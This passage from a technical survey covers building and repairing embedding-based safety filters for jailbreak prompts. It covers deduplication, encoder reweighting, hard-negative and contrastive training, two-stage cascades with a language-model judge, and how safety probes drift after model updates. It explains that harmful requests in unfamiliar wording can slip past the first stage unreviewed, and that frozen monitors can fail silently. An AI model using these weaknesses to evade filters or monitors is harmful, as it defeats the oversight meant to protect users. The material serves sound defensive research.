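Safety work also needs its own definition of a duplicate. Two prompts may use the same jailbreak template to ask for different things. The shared template is contamination if the test is meant to measure how the filter handles new templates, but it may not be if the test is meant to measure how the filter handles new kinds of request. Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty with mathematics problems that differ only in their names and numbers, and did not resolve it. A builder has to choose a definition before the search begins,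 because whoever judges the pairs needs a rule.

### Retrieving candidates and judging each pair

The best-supported procedure uses embeddings to find possible duplicates and a separate judgement to decide whether each one is a duplicate. It begins with exact and near-exact matching, which takes little compute and catches verbatim copies. The builder then embeds every test item and training example with the same encoder, and retrieves a fixed number of the nearest training examples for each test item instead of applying a cosine cutoff. If the data includes several languages, the encoder has to handle them all.

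Checking more neighbours finds more duplicates. Only 28% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, while 76% had one in the top 100 of at least one training set. For a test the size of XSTest, which has 450 questions, checking 100 neighbours per question produces 45,000 pairs, which a language model can judge at modest cost. Comparing every question with a million training examples would produce 450 million pairs.

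The judge reads both texts together and answers a specific question, such as "Do these prompts make the same request, so that the same label must apply to both?" This question works for both decontamination and deduplication. For deduplication, the builder retrieves neighbours from within the training set. The question lets the judge distinguish "feed her cat" from "poison her cat", which Jaccard and cosine similarity cannot do reliably.

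The judge also needs testing. Spiesberger and colleagues tested theirs on 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It identified at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs, but it missed up to 30% of the pairs in which one problem was only part of the other and wrongly marked up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates.

Even a 5.5% false-positive rate produces many errors when most candidates are not duplicates. If 450 of the 45,000 pairs are real duplicates, a judge with those rates would find about 430 of them and wrongly flag up to 2,450 others. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model review everything the first one flagged, and a safety team could do the same or have people read the flagged pairs. The hand-labelled sample should include prompts that differ by one decisive word, since deleting those by mistake does the most harm.

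## Repairing the filter and testing whether the repair works

A builder can repair an embedding filter by reweighting the numbers in its embeddings, retraining the encoder on lookalikes, or adding a second model that reads the texts themselves. Reweighting takes almost no computing, retraining takes new examples and hours of computing, and a second model adds computing for every prompt it reads. All three have reduced errors in tests, though most of those tests were not of safety filters, and the gains are often smaller than they first look. Reweighting added 2.4 percentage points on a benchmark other than the one that supplied its examples. After retraining, one encoder still ranked the wrong text above the right one 71% of the time. A second model brought larger gains, but it cannot catch attacks that the encoder doesn't pass to it.

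### Reweighting a fixed encoder

Cosine similarity weights every number in an embedding equally. If some of those numbers change more than others when a sentence is negated, giving them more weight should lower the similarity between a sentence and its negation without changing the encoder. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested this idea on ten encoders.

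The method needs triplets, each with a sentence $T$, a paraphrase $P$ and a negation $N$. For the $k$-th number in the embeddings, it calculates how much that number helps to place the paraphrase closer than the negation:

$$v_k=\frac{T_kP_k}{\|T\|\,\|P\|}-\frac{T_kN_k}{\|T\|\,\|N\|}$$

It averages this over all the triplets and divides by the largest average to get $\bar v_k$. The weight is then

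$$w_k=\frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar v_j}}$$

where a larger $a$ favours the useful numbers more strongly. The software multiplies every embedding by these weights before it computes a cosine.

Suppose the embeddings are (3, 1, 0) for a sentence, (3, 1, 3) for its paraphrase and (3, −1, 0) for its negation. The negation's cosine similarity to the sentence is 0.80 and the paraphrase's is 0.73, so the filter wrongly ranks the negation as closer. Only the second number differs between the sentence and its negation, so it gets the largest weight. Doubling that number in all three embeddings lowers the negation's similarity to 0.38 and raises the paraphrase's to 0.77.

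Real encoders gained much less. Cao made the training negations with a tool that adds or removes words like "not". On new sentences of the same kind, average accuracy rose by 4.5 points, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. A harder benchmark, SemAntoNeg, combines negation with antonyms, so an encoder has to match "not closed" with "open". The table shows accuracy on SemAntoNeg, where guessing would give 33%.

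| Encoder | Weights from simple negations | Weights from 200 SemAntoNeg examples |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 47.1% → 47.2% | 48.0% → 65.7% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.8% → 60.9% | 61.5% → 75.2% |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.7% → 68.7% | 65.4% → 79.9% |
| Average of ten encoders | 53.6% → 56.0% | 54.1% → 68.0% |

(The starting values differ slightly because the last column leaves out the part of the benchmark that supplied training examples.)

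Weights fitted to two hundred examples from the benchmark itself helped nearly six times as much as weights learned elsewhere. This is encouraging for a builder who can write a few hundred triplets of the kind the filter gets wrong. It also means the weights mostly learn one kind of edit, so weights fitted to negation may not help when an edit changes the dose or swaps the victim.

The repair suits filters that rely on cosine similarity, such as attack libraries and case retrieval. It does little for a logistic regression on embeddings, which already learns a weight for each embedding dimension. No set of weights can restore a distinction that the encoder has lost.

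### Training on sentences that share their words

Retraining the encoder can fix more, because it changes what the embedding contains. It usually involves training on hard negatives, which are texts that look like matches but aren't.

The idea owes much to *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs that share many words, some of them paraphrases and some not. A typical non-paraphrase pairs "flights from New York to Florida" with "flights from Florida to New York". Older paraphrase data had few such pairs, so a model could do well by treating shared words as proof of shared meaning. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports that BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 91.3% on ordinary question pairs and 32.2% on the PAWS questions.

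Training on PAWS raised the best models' accuracy from below 40% to 85% without hurting their results on older tasks. It helped because models could no longer rely on word overlap to identify paraphrases. *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022) measured overlap with the Jaccard index and found similar values for paraphrases and non-paraphrases in PAWS, while in two other datasets the paraphrases shared more words.

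But models that could not relate distant words to one another failed even after training on PAWS. Deng's results on PAWS-X, the multilingual version of PAWS, showed that separate embeddings have a related weakness.

### How a hard negative changes the loss

In the contrastive loss, how hard training pushes on each negative depends on its share of the total:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{\cos(q,d_j)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{\cos(q,d_i)/\tau}}$$

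A negative with a share near zero has almost no effect on the encoder. One with a share near 1 dominates the update.

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) provides realistic values. The study paired each of about 83,000 texts with two versions written by a language model, a rewrite that kept the facts and a near-copy that changed one of them, such as "magnesium" to "beryllium". Before training, an 80-million-parameter encoder gave the rewrites an average cosine of 0.827 with the originals and the near-copies 0.992. Training used a temperature $\tau$ of 0.05 and batches of 16 triplets, so each text also had 30 unrelated negatives.

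Suppose the unrelated texts score 0.2. With only those as negatives, the loss is about 0.0001. Adding the altered copy raises the loss to 3.3, and the copy gets 96% of the weight.

After 20 to 30 hours of training on one graphics processor, the rewrite's score had risen relative to the altered copy's in 98.5% of the test triplets. The share of triplets in which the rewrite scored higher than the altered copy rose from 0.4% to 29.4%. The altered copy still scored higher in the other 71%, even though the same process produced the training and test data.

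This test is deliberately one-sided. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals and used different words, while the altered copies were nearly identical to the originals. As with Frias's natural test set, a low score does not show that the encoder is insensitive to meaning. The study has no pairs with equal word overlap, which would show how much the training improved the encoder's sensitivity to facts.

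As a side effect, the training taught Adeola's encoder to penalise missing information as well as altered information. Accuracy fell from 71% to 53% for a classifier that used the encoder's embeddings to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between the encoder's cosines and experts' ratings of summary faithfulness fell from 0.21 to 0.02. Penalising missing information would probably hurt a safety filter too, because a short harmful request inside a long story only partly matches a stored attack.

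### Better and worse hard negatives

The improvement seems to come from the hard negatives, not from extra training in general. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen encoder to find answers and translations when the collection also contained paraphrases of the query. The encoder learned to pass over these paraphrases when similar ones were included among the training negatives. Its results on that test stayed flat when it was trained with the same data and settings but without those negatives.

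The source of the negatives matters as much as their number. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, trained search encoders on negatives that a language model had invented. With only invented negatives, the encoder scored near zero on three of four benchmarks. Mixing three invented negatives with fifteen real ones per query lowered the score on three of the four, by up to 3.6 points.

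The encoder had learned to recognise the language model's style. Once it could tell invented texts from real ones, it could push all the invented ones away regardless of meaning, and their weight in the loss fell more than a thousandfold. Shire and Kim's detector, which learned to pass invented harmless prompts but not collected ones, may have relied on a similar shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues got better results with more careful negatives. Their language model listed what a passage had to contain to answer the query, then wrote one that broke exactly one of those requirements while imitating the style of real documents. They also added a penalty for letting the generated passages cluster at one level of similarity. The combination beat training on real negatives alone on all four benchmarks, by 1.9 points on average.

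Builders who search a collection for hard negatives usually drop the most similar candidates, because some will be true matches that nobody labelled. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), for example, keeps only candidates that score below 95% of the true match's score. In Adeola's data, nearly every altered copy scored higher than the true match, so this rule would have removed almost all of the examples most needed to train the encoder. Builders of safety filters should check the labels of such pairs by hand instead of dropping them.

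The other risk is relying too heavily on hard negatives. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), which describes a sentence encoder for many languages, reports that hard negatives greatly reduced errors on a difficult translation-matching test but hurt results on the ordinary one. Giving hard negatives their own term in the loss, separate from the easy negatives, balanced performance on the two tests.

An encoder can also learn to detect negation without learning to distinguish what is negated. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) discusses an image–text encoder trained on negated captions that placed "not X" at nearly the same point whatever X was. The word "not" appeared in every negated example while each object appeared in only a few, so the encoder mainly learned to separate negated captions from the rest. A text encoder with this fault would separate "do not open the valve" from "open the valve" but not from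 "do not close the valve". A test set should therefore vary what its sentences negate.

### Contrastive training on safety labels

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, applied contrastive training to a safety filter directly. They drew pairs of labelled prompts and treated two harmful prompts, or two harmless ones, as a match. A harmful prompt with a harmless one was a mismatch. The loss was

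$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{p}\sum_{n}e^{\lambda(s_n-s_p)}\Big)$$

where $s_p$ is the cosine of a matching pair, $s_n$ that of a mismatched pair, and $\lambda$ a constant that magnifies the difference. The loss is large whenever a mismatched pair scores above a matching one.

They then grouped the harmful examples into 4 to 12 clusters, did the same for the harmless ones, and stored the centre of each cluster as a prototype. A new prompt gets the label of its nearest prototype, subject to a threshold, so no separate classifier is needed.

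On four datasets, the training raised this method's accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 points. On WildJailbreak, which includes harmless prompts that imitate attacks, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.2%. A logistic regression on the same embeddings gained less, between 3.8 and 12.6 points, because it started out more accurate.

None of this tests for a lexical confound. Qiu and Li formed pairs by label alone, so most mismatched pairs would also differ in subject, and few would pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one that uses similar words. In a training set with several thousand harmless prompts, random pairing would rarely match "How do I kill a person?" with the question about a Python process. The test sets were ordinary benchmarks, in which harmful and harmless prompts were not matched for shared words.

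The closest thing to such a test used 160 harmless conversations that contain toxic vocabulary. The retrained filter flagged 45% of them, but none of 168 harmless conversations without it. Toxic words evidently still had a strong effect after the repair. The study does not report how the original encoder did on these conversations, so it is unclear whether the training reduced the problem or made it worse.

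The gains also shrank on other data. When Qiu and Li trained on one dataset and tested on another, accuracy averaged 72%, or 68% without the two tests in which some prompts appeared in both the training and test data.

Training by label changes what the similarity score measures. Two harmful prompts about unrelated subjects should now score as highly similar. This suits a filter that only has to separate two classes, but it suits retrieving precedents or finding duplicates poorly, because the subject matters there.

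Builders can also repair the training data without building pairs. They can add harmless sentences that contain flagged tokens, as Li and Liu did, or remove examples whose label can be predicted from a single word. For contrastive training, a better way to address the confound is to give each prompt a rewording with the same label and a lookalike with the other label. For the Python question, these could be "What command stops a running script?" and "How do I kill a person?"

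### Adding a second model that reads both texts

The repair that takes the most compute leaves the encoder unchanged but uses it only to select candidates. A cross-encoder, an entailment model or a language-model judge then classifies each candidate.

*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain on pairs of passages that differ mainly by a negation. Each pair comes with two questions, and each passage is the right answer to one of them. The first stage combined an encoder with two other search methods, and the second stage rescored the first stage's top 20 results.

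| Ranking | Right passage scored higher | Right for both questions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 52.3% | 10.8% |
| With a BGE cross-encoder | 69.8% | 43.4% |
| With the language model Qwen3-14B | 77.4% | 59.0% |

Independent guesses would get both questions right 25% of the time. The first stage got both right only 10.8% of the time because it tended to pick the same passage for both questions.

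Of the two second models, the cross-encoder corrected 788 rankings and spoiled 310, while Qwen corrected 753 and spoiled 65. Qwen graded each passage separately from 0 to 4, and in 27% of cases it gave both passages the same grade, usually the highest. These ties account for 61% of its failures. When the grades differed, the ranking was right 92% of the time. A judge given both texts at once and asked about the difference between them might avoid many of these ties, but Bian and colleagues did not test that.

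Qwen, the better judge, is also far slower. On one graphics processor, the cross-encoder scored about 55,500 pairs in six minutes. Qwen, which reasons before it answers, took about 6.5 hours for a similar number. The two runs processed pairs differently, so the ratio of about 60 is only a rough guide.

Processing both texts together does not by itself remove the lexical confound. Only one of the cross-encoders in Deng's comparison did well on rearranged sentences, and the entailment model that Frias tried dropped close to chance on a second author's text. In a safety-filtering example from *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a cross-encoder with no training for the task flagged 85 (36%) of 238 harmless legal questions that contained alarming words. The second model therefore needs its own test on lookalikes before it is added to the system.

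### How many prompts reach the second stage

In the earlier example, a service receives 100,000 prompts, 500 of them harmful. The builder lowers the first stage's threshold until it flags 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. The first stage then sends 475 harmful and 4,975 harmless prompts to the second stage, which is 5,450 in all, or about one in eighteen of the total.

If the two stages make their errors independently, their rates multiply, as *Agentic Security* (2026) explains:

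$$\text{TPR}=\text{TPR}_1\cdot\text{TPR}_2\qquad \text{FPR}=\text{FPR}_1\cdot\text{FPR}_2$$

Let the second model flag 90% of the harmful prompts it receives. The result depends heavily on how it treats the harmless ones.

| Second model | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 475 | 4,975 | 9% |
| Flags 2% of the harmless prompts it receives | 428 | 100 | 81% |
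| Flags 36% of them | 428 | 1,777 | 19% |

The number of false alarms depends on how often the second model errs on the harmless prompts that reach it, and those prompts reach it because they resemble attacks. The 2% would be a fair estimate of that error rate if the two models' errors were unrelated. The last row takes the rate from *COGNIT-Guard*. If the second model repeated all of the first one's mistakes, the false alarms would stay at 4,975. *Agentic Security* advises choosing a second stage that differs in some important respect, such as its developer or the kind of evidence it uses.

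At the speeds Bian and colleagues recorded, comparing each of the 5,450 prompts with its five nearest stored attacks would take the cross-encoder about three minutes of computing and Qwen about three hours. A user whose prompt goes to Qwen would wait about two seconds if the five comparisons ran one after another.

According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a cheap first stage saves money if the share of prompts it settles alone exceeds its cost divided by the second stage's cost. If an embedding costs one unit and a second-stage judgement costs 100, the first stage has to settle more than 1% of prompts. In the example it settles 94.6%, which reduces the average cost per prompt from 100 units to 6.5.

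Real safety systems may have to send a much larger share of prompts to a bigger model. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) combines a small encoder with a guard model of 8 billion parameters. The F1 score for unsafe prompts was 77.4 when 43% of prompts went to the guard model, and 81.1 when 62% did.

But sending more prompts to the second stage does not always help. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) widened the range of scores that counted as uncertain. On one toxicity dataset, average delay rose from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds, and on several others F1 hardly changed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that, past a certain point, passing more queries from a probe to a language model raised the error rate, although those measurements were very uncertain.

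### Attacks the second model never sees

The combined TPR cannot exceed that of the first stage. In the example, 25 harmful prompts score too low to reach the second model, so even a perfect second model would miss them.

The same limit affected the negation test. In 107 of 2,736 cases, at least one of the two passages fell outside the top 20, so the second model could not compare them and they kept their order from the first stage.

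This makes two-stage filters better at one half of the lexical confound, clearing harmless prompts that contain alarming words, than at the other, catching harmful requests in unfamiliar words. The harmless prompts score high, so the judge reviews them, but the harmful requests score low and pass without review. Systems that send the judge only uncertain cases have the same weakness, because the first stage may confidently classify a harmful request in unfamiliar words as harmless.

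Lowering the first threshold catches more attacks, but it can quickly increase the number of harmless prompts sent to the judge. On JailbreakBench, the library filter of Alanova and colleagues caught 80% of harmful prompts at a looser threshold, but it also flagged 55% of harmless ones. A service with similar traffic would have to send about 55,000 of its 100,000 prompts to the judge and would still miss a fifth of the attacks. Adding BM25 can recover some of the missed attacks, but not those that have no words in common with any library entry and no embedding close to one.

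Reading a sample of the prompts that passed is a weak way to find these misses. With 25 harmful prompts among 94,550, a reviewer who reads 2,000 at random has about a 41% chance of finding at least one. Running known harmful prompts with deliberately unfamiliar wording through the first stage gives a much better estimate of its TPR.

### A protocol for judging the repair

The builder should write down a success criterion before running the repaired filter on the test data. For example, at a 1% FPR on ordinary traffic, the filter must flag at most 10% of harmless lookalikes and catch at least as many attacks from an unseen source as it did before the repair. The criterion has to measure the filter's decisions, because these can get worse even when the embeddings separate more cleanly. In a further experiment, Qiu and Li trained their encoder to separate kinds of harm from one another. The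 standard measure of separation among harmful clusters rose from 0.22 to 0.89 on one dataset, while AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.961.

The next step is to set thresholds for the old and repaired filters so that both have the same FPR on the same harmless prompts. Otherwise, a repair that merely makes the filter more lenient can look like an improvement. When Qiu and Li applied their filters to new datasets, the prototype method was 1.6 points more accurate on average than the logistic regression. It flagged 33% of harmless items, compared with 47% for the regression, but missed 26% of harmful ones, compared with 17%. Much of the difference could come from where the thresholds fell, since the average AUROC differed by only 0.006.

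The filter then needs the matched-pair audit, because ordinary test data can hide the confound completely. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tested whether encoders place people with the same opinion close together. Three encoders did so 58% to 60% of the time on natural statements. When the alternative expressed the opposite opinion in the same vocabulary, they placed it closer 70% to 95% of the time. The builder should count both the pairs the repair fixes and the pairs it breaks, since an overall gain can hide many new errors.

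Two more tests use data that played no part in the repair. One uses a dataset from a new source, and the other uses pairs written by another author. These tests are needed because a gain on one kind of data may not carry over to another. Cao's weights produced a gain of 4.5 points on simple negations, but two encoders gained a tenth of a point or less on the harder benchmark. Every result should give both the share of harmful prompts missed and the share of harmless prompts flagged, with lookalikes and reworded attacks reported separately.

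### Repeating the test when the encoder changes

A classifier is trained on the embeddings of one version of one model. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported that very small changes in those embeddings can ruin it. They trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings from a Qwen model, froze it, and added random noise to the test embeddings. With noise of size 0.02, AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence, so an operator who monitored only confidence could easily have missed the failure.

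The shifts were artificial, and Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently. The shifts were also larger than they suggest. They describe noise of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree, but adding that much noise to each of an embedding's 896 numbers adds a vector about 0.6 long, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. It is also hard to explain why AUROC fell to about chance when they added the *same* small vector to every embedding, since this should leave the order of a linear classifier's scores nearly unchanged.

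Studies of real updates are more reliable. They test probes on language models, but the problem is the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze safety probes on two models and then altered the models in twelve ways. Before the full run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC. Storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory caused a big drop in 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning caused a big drop in 43% to 54% of cases. Retraining the encoder on hard negatives is a form of fine-tuning, so it can break the classifier and thresholds it was meant to help.

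A filter's error rates can also change while its AUROC stays stable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested probes across 16 public model updates, with thresholds set for a 1% FPR. In its 18 main comparisons, AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. But moving a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned one raised its FPR from 1.0% to 15.1%. The share of harmful prompts it caught also rose, from 40% to 79%, so an operator who tracked only that number would have seen an improvement. A later Mistral update cut the catch rate from 74% to 37%.

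Some probes do carry over well. Tsatsos found that probes trained on a base model could still rank prompts on its distilled successors, though at their default threshold they flagged more harmless prompts that sound harmful. The same study of public updates found that the threshold could be corrected without new labels, by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and choosing the threshold again. This returned the FPR to its target in all nine comparisons of the first phase.

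Repairing the ranking and resetting the threshold are separate tasks. Duan restored AUROC in all 111 degraded cases selected for repair by mapping the new model's activations back towards the old ones. When *Operating-Point Failure* tried such maps, one fitting method left the FPR off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase comparisons, and another did so in six.

After any change to the encoder, the operator has to embed the stored attacks and cases again, retrain any classifier that uses the embeddings, and use harmless prompts to reset the threshold. The operator then has to test the filter on the matched pairs and the unseen source, because a correct false positive rate on ordinary traffic does not show whether the new encoder has started to confuse a different set of lookalikes.
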